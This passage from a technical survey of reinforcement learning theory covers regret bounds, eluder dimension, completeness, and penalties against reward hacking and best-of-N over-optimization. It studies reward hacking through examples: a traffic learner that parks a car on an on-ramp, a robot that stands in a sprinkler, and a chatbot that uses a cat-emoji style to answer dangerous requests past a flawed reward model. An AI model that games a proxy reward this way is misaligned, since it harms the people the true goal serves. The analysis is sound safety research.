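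To bound the regret in terms of C_cov, the proof separates two phases for each pair of a state and an action: an early phase, in which the learner has rarely visited the pair, and a later one. The early phase ends when the visit probabilities of all past policies add up to C_cov times the pair's share of the best possible data set. Since these shares add up to 1, the early phases of all pairs together add at most 2 · C_cov to the regret bound per step of the episode. In the later phase, past data keep the errors small. GOLF never searches for this best data set and does not need it as input, which Xie and colleagues found "somewhat surprising".

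### When the learner has run long enough

Dividing the bound by T gives the average regret per episode. Ignoring the absolute constant, it falls to ε after

T = H² · C_cov · (product of the two logarithms) / ε²

episodes. Take H = 10 and ε = 0.1, and let the product of the logarithms be 20 for simplicity. If C_cov is 10, for example because the environment has five hidden states and two actions, the learner needs about 2 million episodes. If C_cov is 1,000,000, it needs about 200 billion. At one episode per second, the first run takes 23 days and the second about 6,300 years.

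The real logarithms are larger. For a million candidate functions and δ = 0.05, solving the equation with them gives about 67 million episodes in one case and 15 trillion in the other, which is still more than 200,000 times as many. A user who does not know C_cov cannot tell from the theorem alone when the learner has run long enough.

Aᴴ is always a safe value for C_cov. A policy that picks among A actions uniformly at random imitates any sequence of H actions with probability at least 1/Aᴴ, so C_cov is never larger than Aᴴ. With four actions and ten steps, this bound is the 1,048,576 from above, and a user who relies on it has to plan for thousands of years even if the true value is 10. With 100 steps, the bound is about 10⁶⁰.

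Data cannot safely lower this upper bound. Calculating C_cov requires knowing which states each policy reaches, and therefore knowing the environment. Exploration gives only a lower bound, because an untried sequence of actions may lead to many new states. Someone who built the environment may be able to count its hidden states, but the count can be huge. The old Atari game console has only 128 bytes of memory, which allow 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations, though any one game uses a tiny fraction of them.

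The proof does give the user a way to recognize success during the run. As long as Q* is on GOLF's list, the highest promise is at least the expected reward of the best policy, so average regret is at most the average promise minus the average expected reward of the policies GOLF followed. The user knows the promises and can estimate the expected rewards from the episodes. If the promises average 0.70 and the rewards 0.62 over a million episodes, average regret is at most 0.08 plus a sampling error of about 0.001. Without knowing C_cov, the user can therefore tell when the learner has finished, but cannot say beforehand whether this will take a month or several thousand years.

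This check relies on realizability. If Q* is not in the class, GOLF may discard all the good candidates, and the predicted values can fall to the value of a mediocre policy. The gap between predicted and actual return then closes while the learner is still far from optimal. The check also requires running GOLF, which must find the remaining candidate with the highest predicted value, and this is a hard optimization problem for large classes such as neural networks.

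Low regret is also a weak safety guarantee. Since an episode's reward cannot fall below 0, a disaster adds at most 1 to the regret. An average regret of 0.1 over 2 million episodes therefore allows 200,000 episodes to fail completely. GOLF deliberately tries whatever looks promising and is still uncertain, whereas some safety proposals call for a learner that avoids exploring.

### Eluder dimension

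While coverability counts the places a learner might have to visit, the eluder dimension measures how far observations in some places determine the values elsewhere. Russo and Van Roy introduced it for bandits in 2013, in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*. They illustrate it with a politician who tries to hide her position from reporters but has to tell them something new each time. The eluder dimension corresponds to the number of statements she can make before her position is clear.

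An action a is ε-dependent on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ if all pairs of functions f and g in the class that satisfy

√( Σ (f(aᵢ) − g(aᵢ))² ) ≤ ε

also satisfy |f(a) − g(a)| ≤ ε. In that case, functions that agree on the earlier actions cannot differ much on the new one. Otherwise the new action can still bring a surprise. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every action can still bring a surprise after all the earlier ones, measured at one common scale no smaller than ε.

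The eluder dimension of a linear class is small. If a price is the weighted sum of three known features, three well-chosen exact measurements determine the weights, and therefore every other price. With d weights and a tolerance of ε, the eluder dimension is of order d · ln(1/ε).

The eluder dimension is large when each trial reveals only the result for the option tried. Suppose that exactly one of 10,000 codes opens a safe. Predicting whether a random code will work is easy, since "no" is wrong only once in 10,000 cases, but finding the right code takes about 5,000 tries on average. Russo and Van Roy use an example of this kind to show why the usual complexity measures for prediction do not work for exploration. The classical measure, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, is 1 here, while the eluder dimension equals the number of codes.

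For an optimistic bandit algorithm, Foster and Rakhlin give a regret of order

√( eluder dimension · T · ln(|F|/δ) ).

The algorithm's confidence width contains only |F| and δ, so the eluder dimension again appears only in the bound. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) extended the idea to environments with many states. Its regret bound also contains a Lipschitz constant for how strongly future reward depends on the next state, which is a property of the unknown environment. Its algorithm does not need this constant, but it does need a prior distribution over environments.

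Unlike coverability, the eluder dimension depends only on the class, which the user chose. One could therefore calculate it in principle. For neural networks, however, the answer is discouraging. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, consider a single ReLU neuron, which outputs a weighted sum of d inputs plus an offset if the result is positive, and zero otherwise. If R limits the size of the weights and the offset together, the eluder dimension is at least

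(R / 4ε)^(d/2).

With R = 1, ε = 0.01 and 20 inputs, that is about 95 trillion.

The proof sets the offset so that the neuron responds only to inputs very close to one direction. A high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many directions so far apart that a neuron tuned to one outputs zero at all the others. Finding zero output at some of these directions therefore doesn't rule out any of the rest.

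Some problems with a ReLU neuron are still tractable. Foster and Rakhlin call the eluder dimension "overly pessimistic" and give the example of rewards of the form 1 − ReLU(weighted sum). The eluder dimension of this class is also exponential in d, but a different algorithm achieves regret that grows only polynomially with d. These reward functions are concave, so a learner can climb towards the maximum from anywhere. The functions in the proof by Li and colleagues have no such slope. Each trial rules out only directions close to it, so every algorithm needs a long search.

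Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, find a similar problem in logistic models, which turn a weighted sum into a probability. Their example is online advertising, where few people click on even the best advertisement. Regret should then be low, but the usual eluder dimension can grow exponentially with S, the largest size that the class allows for the weight vector, which cancels the advantage. They therefore count only surprises among functions that already predict almost as well as the true one. Nobody knows which functions these are, but nobody needs to, because the restriction is used only in the analysis.

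The improved bound still contains a term of order e^S. This term matters less as the number of rounds grows, but it is about 22,000 for S = 10 and 485 million for S = 20. The algorithm also uses S to set its confidence width, so the user has to know an upper bound on the size of the true weights. The guarantee therefore again requires an input constant, along with realizability.

### Completeness

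GOLF's theorem assumes Bellman completeness, which means that the class for step h contains the backup of every function in the class for step h + 1. This membership assumption implies realizability, which requires only that the class contain the true value function for each step. No reward is left after the last step, so the backup of zero is the true value function for the last step. The backup of that function is the true one for the step before, and so on to the start of the episode. Completeness is stronger than realizability because the class must also contain the backups of all the wrong candidates.

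GOLF needs these extra functions because outcomes are random. Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to two states, to which a candidate assigns values of 1 and 0. The correct backup is 0.5, but its average squared mismatch is still 0.25, all from noise. GOLF removes the noise by subtracting the mismatch of the best fit. Now suppose the class contains only the value 0.9 for this action. The candidate and the best fit both have a mismatch of 0.41, so the difference is zero and GOLF misses an error of 0.4. It can then keep an overoptimistic candidate on its list and follow it indefinitely. The user can at least see that something is wrong in this case, because the gap between predicted and actual rewards never closes.

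Enlarging a function class can only help with realizability, and Gene Li considers it plausible that the very large neural networks practitioners use contain a function close to the truth. But adding a single function to a complete class can make it incomplete, as he points out in *An Incomplete Theory for RL*.

In a two-step example, the first action leads to state A or state B, and the final reward is 0.5 in both. A class that contains only the correct function for each step is complete. If the user adds a wrong candidate for the second step that predicts 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, its backup assigns 0.9 to the action that leads to A and 0.1 to the other action. The class has no such function for the first step, so it is no longer complete, although it still contains the correct functions. The user could add the missing function, but would have to know which action leads where, which is what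 the learner is supposed to find out.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes completeness as "rarely verifiable in advance" and instead recommends a diagnostic based on the remaining Bellman errors. For the same reason, Xie and colleagues call one of their results, for environments with few hidden states and much irrelevant background, a "luckiness" guarantee. They do not know how to construct a complete class for every such environment, but GOLF succeeds whenever the class happens to be complete.

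Li presents it as an open problem whether online learning needs completeness or whether coverability and realizability are enough. The researchers who stated the problem formally suspect that these two conditions are not enough. They also showed that a variant of GOLF works without completeness if the learner can return to states it has already seen and continue from there, as it can in a simulator.

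Foster and colleagues answered the corresponding question for offline learning in 2022, proving that realizability and concentrability together are not enough, as *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) recounts. Completeness does not always make efficient offline learning possible either. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) constructs problems where it is impossible even though a class of only four functions is both realizable and complete and the data cover the best policy well.

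### What theorists use these constants for

Theorists use quantities such as C_cov to find out which problems are learnable at all and why an algorithm works, and this has produced usable advice. They do not expect anyone to know the value of C_cov before running an algorithm.

Before coverability, a common measure was the Bellman-eluder dimension, which applies the idea of surprises to Bellman errors. Xie and colleagues construct an environment with d irrelevant background states in which this measure grows in proportion to d, while coverability stays constant and GOLF's regret grows only with the square root of ln d. For a million background states, ln d is about 14. A large constant in a bound may therefore reflect the analysis more than the difficulty of the problem. OLIVE, however, does fail in this environment, because it averages Bellman errors before judging them, and positive and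 negative errors cancel out. A designer can conclude that squared errors are the better test.

Foster and Rakhlin use an example to argue against optimism itself. The learner has 1,024 ordinary actions and ten low-reward actions that each reveal one binary digit of the best action's number. An optimistic learner never tries the ten because it knows their rewards are low. Its regret over a million rounds is of order 32,000, compared with order 50 for a learner that tries each of the ten a few times. Foster and Rakhlin also describe an algorithm that weighs the information an action provides against the reward lost by taking it.

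All this helps someone choose between algorithms, but it does not give the size of C_cov in a particular factory or hospital. Xie and colleagues say only that they hope coverability will guide the design of practical algorithms.

### What recent results still assume

Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended these guarantees to new situations, mostly with the same assumptions. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) adds formal privacy protection and still assumes completeness and low coverability. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) assumes deterministic transitions and completeness for a linear class. One result in *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) assumes completeness and a limit on the coverability of every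 model in a given set. This limit is a stronger assumption than one on the true environment alone, but a user could in principle check it because the models are written down. The user would still have to assume that the true environment is one of them.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that receive a single reward at the end of each episode, as when people rate a chatbot's whole answer or doctors see a patient's outcome only after the full treatment. The algorithm fits value functions and a model of the individual rewards at the same time. It needs on the order of C_cov · H³/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors and the complexity of the classes. The number of episodes therefore again depends on the coverability C_cov, which does not appear in the algorithm.

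Unlike GOLF's theorem, this one allows the classes to miss the truth by a small approximation error. The price is high. The final policy may fall short of the best one by an additional amount of order

C_cov · H² · ln T · (approximation error).

With H = 10 and C_cov = 10, and ignoring the logarithm, an approximation error of 0.001 becomes an added loss of 1, the whole range of possible rewards. With C_cov = 1,000,000, the approximation error must be below one in a billion to keep the added loss under 0.1. The theorem also uses the approximation error to choose the algorithm's setting for balancing optimism against fit. Unless that error is zero, the user therefore has to supply a constant that describes the distance to the unknown truth.

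Learning can also be far harder when the only reward comes at the end of an episode. Chen and colleagues construct a problem with only two steps and known transitions in which a learner with a reward at each step needs on the order of d²/ε² episodes, where d is the number of parameters in the reward function. With only a final reward, every learner needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with d.

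Guarantees for environments with deterministic transitions can drop the completeness assumption. Text generation is one such environment, because adding a given word to a text has only one possible result. But each text is a separate state, as in the example with 4¹⁰ pairs, so coverability over a rich set of policies is extremely large. Theorists who study language models therefore often ask instead how likely the model already is to produce a good response.

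## Reward hacking: a guarantee that needs the correlation between proxy and true reward

Reward hacking happens when a learner scores well on the measure it optimizes but does badly at what people wanted. The exploration guarantees above assume that the learner observes the true reward. Designers often have to use a proxy instead, because nobody can write down the true reward. One theorem bounds how far the true reward can fall when a learner optimizes a proxy, and gives a penalty that prevents reward hacking. The right penalty size depends on the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. In the supporting experiments, the researchers chose the penalty by trial.

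### Correlation under a base policy

To prove the theorem in *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) first had to define reward hacking. A bad result from a proxy unrelated to the goal is unsurprising and hardly counts as hacking. A mediocre result from a sensible proxy doesn't count either. Skalse and colleagues had earlier defined "unhackable" proxies, but essentially only rescaled copies of the true reward met their definition.

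Laidlaw and colleagues define both proxy correlation and reward hacking relative to a base policy, which represents the behavior the designer had in mind, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

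In their traffic simulator, for example, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is high when commutes are short, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. With normal driving, the two are correlated. But a learner that maximizes average speed parks a car on the on-ramp. Traffic on the highway then flows freely, while the cars behind the parked one wait forever.

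### The bound and its penalty

The theorem needs a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. Each policy has an occupancy, which is the share of time it spends in each pair of a state and an action, with later steps counting less. The chi-squared divergence between the two occupancies is

χ² = (average of new share / base share) − 1,

where the average is over the pairs that the new policy visits. Concentrability, in the previous section, used the largest value of a similar ratio. If the new policy always does something that the base policy does 1% of the time, χ² is 99. If the base policy does it once in a million times, χ² is 999,999.

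A gain is the new policy's average reward minus the base policy's. Let σ_proxy and σ_true be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Then

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain / σ_proxy − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ].

This holds for every policy that only does things the base policy sometimes does. To prove it, Laidlaw and colleagues rescale both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1, and split the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². A new policy can reach situations where the remainder is large more often, which raises the proxy without raising the true reward. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits this gain to √((1 − r²) · χ²), so any further proxy gain must come from the true reward.

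Suppose the proxy gain is 2 standard deviations and χ² is 9. With r = 0.9, the theorem subtracts 0.436 × 3, or 1.31, and the true reward must rise by at least 0.77 standard deviations. With r = 0.5, it subtracts 2.60, and the true reward may fall by up to 1.2 standard deviations.

Since the learner cannot maximize the true reward directly, it maximizes the part of the bound that it can influence:

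proxy reward − λ · √χ², with λ = σ_proxy · √(1 − r²).

For r = 0.9, λ is 0.44 σ_proxy, and for r = 0.5 it is 0.87 σ_proxy. The base policy has no proxy gain and no divergence, so its bound is 0. A policy that actually maximizes the penalized reward has a bound of at least 0, so it earns at least as much true reward as the base policy, but it may not earn more. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where some policy beats the base policy on both rewards, but no policy has a bound above 0.

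For any given policy, the bound rises with r, so it stays valid if r is underestimated but may fail if r is overestimated. Setting λ = σ_proxy is valid for every positive correlation. However, the proxy gain, in standard deviations, never exceeds √χ², so this penalty cancels every gain and gives the learner no reason to leave the base policy. A huge norm bound in SafeOpt has the same drawback.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually uses a different penalty. A reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers train a language model to score highly on it. To keep the language model close to its starting point, they penalize the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probabilities and the starting model's. The KL divergence is 4.6 for behavior with a base rate of 1% and only 13.8 for behavior with a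 base rate of one in a million, so it penalizes very unusual behavior much less.

The usual penalty also compares only the actions chosen in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement in general, because small changes in the actions can add up. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks similar to the base policy, but the patient's blood glucose goes far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that writes one answer per prompt, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancies.

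### Five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on the traffic simulator and four other tasks. In the pandemic task, a policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political downsides. In glucose control, the true reward measures the patient's health and the proxy emphasizes the price of insulin. In the chatbot task, a small reward model is the proxy and a much larger one serves as the true reward. In the last task, a robot waters tomatoes in a toy grid, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered.

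They trained each version with five random seeds. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) for each penalty type at its best size. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
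| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy hacked its proxy. With the best χ² penalty, every policy did better than the base policy. The penalty closed most of the gap to training on the true reward in glucose control, but less than half of it in the pandemic task. In the tomato task, the penalized policy outperformed the one trained on the true reward, which was meant as an upper limit, so the policy trained on the true reward can't have been optimal.

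### Choosing the penalty by its results

The formula for λ requires the correlation r, but Laidlaw and colleagues did not calculate λ from a measured correlation. They tried values of λ from σ_proxy down to 0.01 σ_proxy, or down to 0.0001 σ_proxy for the chatbot, and reported the value with the best true reward.

Solving the formula for r gives the smallest correlation for which a given λ is large enough:

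r = √( 1 − (λ/σ_proxy)² ).

For λ = 0.01 σ_proxy, this is 0.99995. The next table applies the formula to the best-performing χ² penalties, using σ_proxy and the full results from the paper's appendix. The last column gives the largest penalty below the best-performing one at which the median true reward fell below that of the base policy.

| Environment | Best λ | r must be at least | Hacking begins at |
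|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.2 σ_proxy | 0.98 | 0.05 σ_proxy |
| Pandemic | 0.02 σ_proxy | 0.9998 | 0.01 σ_proxy |
| Glucose | 0.2 σ_proxy | 0.98 | 0.05 σ_proxy |
| Tomatoes | 0.2 σ_proxy | 0.98 | 0.02 σ_proxy |

The paper's scatter plots show that the proxy and the true reward are correlated in all five environments, but the size of the correlation was not used to choose λ. At r = 0.9, which most people would consider a very good correlation for a proxy, all four winning penalties are less than half as large as the theorem prescribes.

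The formula does not apply directly to the chatbot, because the researchers penalized χ² instead of √χ². The best coefficient was 0.0008. At the optimum, this coefficient is equivalent to a λ of 0.0016 · √χ², which depends on how far the trained model has moved from the base model.

The inequality itself still covers the winning policies, since it holds however someone trained them, provided that they stay within what the base policy sometimes does. But with too small a λ, the right-hand side may be negative. If a policy exactly maximizes the reward with penalty λ = c · σ_proxy, its proxy gain is at least c · √χ² standard deviations. The theorem then guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than

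(√(1 − r²) − c) / r · √χ²

standard deviations. For c = 0.2, r = 0.9 and χ² = 9, that is a possible loss of 0.79. Unless r is at least 0.98, the theorem does not explain why the winning policies in traffic, glucose control and the tomato grid beat the base policy. The evidence that they did is that the simulators calculated the true reward.

Laidlaw (2025) described the method as a way to "provably increase the true reward, even without access to it" in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a short talk about the paper. This is correct if you have a reliable lower bound on r and find a policy whose bound is positive. The experiments do not test that case, because the researchers used the true reward to choose λ.

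Choosing λ by the best true reward also tends to pick a value not far above the point where hacking begins. In the pandemic task, halving the chosen λ lowered the true reward from −11.17 to −27.16. In traffic, halving it left the median almost unchanged, but the standard deviation across seeds rose from 0.06 to 30, so one or two of the five runs must have done very badly. In glucose control, four of the seven values tried gave a worse result than the base policy. As with SafeOpt, such a search is harmless in a simulator but could harm real patients.

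A practitioner who can measure the true reward of each trained policy can compare those policies with the base policy without the theorem, though the comparison has to account for the practitioner having picked the best of many settings.

### The divergence is an estimate too

Even with the right λ, the learner needs to know χ². For a chatbot, one can calculate the ratios from the probabilities that the two models assign to sampled answers. In the other environments, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. Its output estimates each ratio, and the average of the ratios gives χ².

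Rare but extreme ratios can make up most of this average, and they are the hardest to estimate. To keep training stable, the researchers also discard the top and bottom 1% of values before averaging. Suppose the new policy spends 0.5% of its time in situations that are 10,000 times rarer under the base policy. These situations add 50 to χ², but the trimmed average leaves them out.

In glucose control, the largest penalty, λ = σ_proxy, should in theory rule out hacking for any positive correlation, but training with it gave a median true reward of −113.3, far below the base policy's −72.6. The most likely explanations are that training did not find the best policy for the penalized reward, or that the discriminator's estimate of the divergence was inaccurate.

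Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the original method gives the discriminator too few training steps. When they ran it in the tomato grid, the learner spent between 0.15% and 3.2% of its time in state-action pairs absent from a sample of base-policy runs. If the base policy never visits such a pair, χ² is infinite and the theorem does not apply. Training the discriminator longer helped, but their bound on the estimation error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so a tenfold reduction can take 10,000 times as much data.

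### Planning for the worst true reward

Liu and colleagues also derive a sharper guarantee. They consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and look for the policy that does best if the worst of them is the real one. With g for the proxy gain in standard deviations, their bound is

true gain / σ_true ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − g² ).

In the earlier example with g = 2 and χ² = 9, the new bound guarantees a gain of 0.83 for r = 0.9, compared with 0.77 from the original theorem. For r = 0.5, the bound on the loss falls from 1.20 to 0.94. But both bounds become positive at the same correlation, √(1 − g²/χ²), which is 0.745 here. The new bound is tighter, but it doesn't guarantee improvement for any additional policies.

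Liu and colleagues object that nobody can use the true reward to choose λ in practice, because it is unknown during training. Their new method still needs a value for r, so they train a policy for each of several values and keep the policy with the highest worst-case reward, which requires no access to the true reward. The selected values of r were 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose control, and 0.4 for both tomatoes and the chatbot.

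These numbers are not estimates of the actual correlation. Each policy's worst case is calculated with the r used to train it, and a higher r usually makes the worst case milder because it excludes more of the bad possibilities. In glucose control, the worst-case reward went from −318 at r = 0.1 to −1.7 at r = 0.9. The method can therefore select a high r simply because that r assumes a better proxy. For tomatoes, the choice of r = 0.4 does not follow the stated rule according to the worst-case column in the appendix, where r = 0.2 scores higher (−0.72 versus −1.37). However, the policy for r = 0.4 has the best true reward, and it almost never enters situations missing from the base policy's sample.

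On this scale, the base policy scores 0 whatever the true reward is. The four policies that Liu and colleagues chose for the simulators all have negative worst-case rewards, from −1.4 for tomatoes to −268 for traffic. An exact solution would score at least 0, so training fell well short of one, and the guarantee does not rule out hacking for any of the four. All four still beat the base policy on the true reward, but the evidence for this comes from the simulators, as it did for the original method.

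The two groups' results also disagree. Liu and colleagues ran the original method in the tomato grid with the λ that the formula prescribes for each of nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9. The true reward was below 1 every time, compared with about 6 for the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues reported 8.0 and 8.6 with λ in the same range. Details of the training apparently matter as much as λ does.

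Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither method has a principled way to choose r. When nothing is known about r, they suggest starting with a moderate value, since 0.3 to 0.4 worked best in the two environments where they tested this.

### When the correlation can be known

Unlike the norm in SafeOpt, r is an average over situations that the base policy visits, so users can estimate it by running that policy, having people judge the true reward in a random sample of situations, and calculating the correlation with the proxy. Liu and colleagues propose this and recommend a standard confidence interval based on Fisher's z-transformation. If 100 independent samples give a correlation of 0.9, the 95% interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.93. A cautious user would take 0.85 and raise λ from 0.44 to 0.53 σ_proxy.

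Estimating r requires judging only familiar behavior, so it is much easier than tuning λ by the true reward, which requires judging every trained policy, including those that have learned to exploit the proxy. A hundred judgments may also be enough to estimate r when they would be far too few to train on.

However, the interval assumes roughly bell-shaped data, and rare disasters can make it useless, as the fires did for the parcel company. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward exactly, except that in one situation in 100,000 the true reward is 1,000 standard deviations lower than the proxy. The actual correlation is then about 0.3. A user who samples 1,000 situations will see no such case 99% of the time, and will then calculate a correlation of 1 and set λ to zero.

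Even a large sample doesn't help when people cannot judge the true reward, as with the assistant trained on user ratings. Laidlaw and colleagues had a version of this problem in the chatbot task. They used a large reward model in place of the true reward, but they did not train a policy on it because they found that a learner could hack it too.

### Low average error and high regret

Developers of a learned reward model usually know its average error on test data, and Laidlaw and colleagues show how to use this to bound the correlation r. If the mean squared error under the base policy is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε. An error of 2% of the variance thus ensures a correlation of at least 0.98, but a low average error is not enough to make a reward model safe to optimize.

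In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) use the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a reward model has a low average error but leads to a bad policy. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε on it leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit L. The error is measured as a fraction of the range of rewards, and regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

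If the data cover every pair of a state and an action, a small enough ε always makes them safe. However, the ε that they can guarantee is at most

(smallest share of any pair in the data) · L / √2.

With a million pairs, the smallest share cannot exceed one in a million. For L = 0.1, the average error must then be below 0.00000007 of the range. The exact version of this bound cannot be improved by more than a factor of √2.

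For a realistic ε, the data are unsafe if some bad policy stays within situations that make up less than a share ε of the data, because the reward model can be completely wrong about those situations without exceeding the permitted error. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot whose training data include many refusals of dangerous requests, but almost no harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. If the reward model gives that style high reward, its average error hardly changes, and the chatbot can learn to answer dangerous requests in it. With enough such styles, no data set is safe. For ε = 0.01, a hundred that do not overlap are enough, because at least one of them must make up 1% of the data or less.

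This analysis is worst-case, so a data distribution counts as unsafe if it allows even one bad reward model, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri and colleagues do not establish how much these cases contribute to the failures of real chatbots.

They prove a similar result for training with a penalty of fixed size. This is consistent with the correlated-proxy theorem, because the theorem's λ grows with the damage the errors can do. Suppose the base model writes one answer in 10,000 in a harmful style. The true reward of these answers is 5 standard deviations below average, but the reward model scores them 5 above. It scores all other answers correctly. Its average error is then 0.001 standard deviations, and the correlation is 0.995. For a model that always answers in the harmful style, the proxy gain is 5 and √χ² is about 100. Under the theorem, λ is about 0.1 σ_proxy,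 which gives a penalty of 10, twice the gain. With λ = 0.01 σ_proxy, the smallest value on the grid for the simulators, the penalty is 1, and the always-harmful model scores higher than the base model.

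## Best-of-N sampling: a guarantee that needs coverage and reward-model error

Developers can also use a reward model without training the language model on it. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. This works with almost any model, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that it can make reward hacking worse if the reward model is flawed. Theorists have worked out the best choice of N and designed another method with a stronger guarantee. The best settings for both depend on how rarely the language model writes good answers and how wrong the reward model is, and developers often know neither.

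Suppose a reward model scores answers from 0 to 1 and makes only one mistake. It gives a score of 1 to a kind of worthless answer that the language model writes once in 10,000 times, and no good answer scores as high. With 10 samples, the chance of selecting such an answer is 0.1%. With 1,000 samples it is about 10%, and with 10,000 it is 63%. A larger N therefore produces more good answers, but also more worthless ones that the reward model overrates.

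The point at which more samples start to lower accuracy varies from task to task. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) measured this in image generation, with a second model picking the best of N images. Over all 398 prompts, accuracy was still rising at 32 images per prompt. On the hard prompts, it rose up to about 120 images and then stayed flat. On prompts that asked for new objects, it peaked at 20 images and was 0.6 points lower at 32.

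### Two unknown numbers

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes one prompt at a time. An algorithm can sample answers from a base model and look up their probabilities and reward-model scores, but it has no access to the true reward. Its regret is how far its average true reward falls below that of a comparison policy.

The first unknown is the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's answers:

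ε² = average of (score − true reward)².

In the example above, the reward model is off by 1 on one answer in 10,000, so ε² is 0.0001 and ε is 0.01.

The second unknown is the coverage coefficient,

C = average of (comparison policy's probability of the answer / base model's probability of it),

where the average is over the answers that the comparison policy writes. This is the χ² divergence from the previous section plus 1. Suppose the comparison policy writes only the correct answers, in the same proportions as the base model does. If the base model is right 10% of the time, C is 10, and if it is right 0.1% of the time, C is 1,000. Coverability describes a whole environment, whereas C describes one base model, one prompt and one comparison policy.

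Huang and colleagues prove that no method can avoid depending on C. For every method and every C of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is a case in which the regret is at least

¼ · √(C · ε²).

More sampling does not help, because the scores don't show which answers the reward model underrates. Suppose the base model writes an excellent kind of answer once in 1,000 samples, and the reward model underrates it by 0.3. This raises the mean squared error by only about 0.0001. A policy that always wrote such answers would have a C of 1,000, and its true reward could be 0.3 higher than its scores.

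### The ideal number of samples

For rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues bound the regret of best-of-N by

O( C · ln(1/ε) / N + √(N · ε²) ),

provided that N is at least of order C · ln(1/ε). The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an answer as good as the comparison policy's. The second term grows because best-of-N can make any answer up to N times as likely as it was under the base model. The mean squared error on the chosen answers can therefore be up to N · ε², and the average error up to the square root of that.

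Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two terms are equal at

N = (C/ε)^(2/3).

With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the ideal N is 100 and each term is 0.1. If C is really 1,000, the first term at N = 100 is 10, which makes the bound useless because regret cannot exceed 1. The right N would have been about 2,150, with each term about 0.46. If a user picks N = 10,000 as a precaution, the second term is 1 and the bound is useless again. SafeOpt users can at least stay safe by overestimating the norm, but here neither a high guess nor a low guess is safe.

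Even with the ideal N, best-of-N does not always give the best possible result. For C = 10, its bound is of order 0.1, while the limit for all methods is of order 0.03. Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems no choice of N closes this gap. Best-of-N comes close to the limit if no single answer has a probability ratio far above the average. This holds when answers are simply right or wrong, as in the earlier example, because every correct answer has the same ratio.

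### InferenceTimePessimism

In best-of-N sampling, N must be both large enough to find good answers and small enough to limit the damage from errors in the scores. Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, which limits that damage with a separate parameter, β.

The algorithm first draws N answers and gives each one a weight:

w = max( 0, (score − λ)/β ).

The algorithm chooses the cutoff λ so that the weights w average 1. It then considers a batch of answers in turn, accepts each with probability w divided by the largest possible weight, and returns the first one accepted. In effect, this multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by w. However large N is, no answer becomes more than about 1/β times as likely as it was under the base model. The algorithm needs on the order of 1/β samples, up to a logarithmic factor.

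Its regret is at most

O( √(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β ).

With a large β, the algorithm stays closer to the base model and misses good answers that the base model rarely writes, so the middle term grows. The last term grows when β is small because the algorithm relies more on the scores. At β = ε/√C, all three terms equal √(C · ε²), which is within a constant factor of the best bound any method can achieve.

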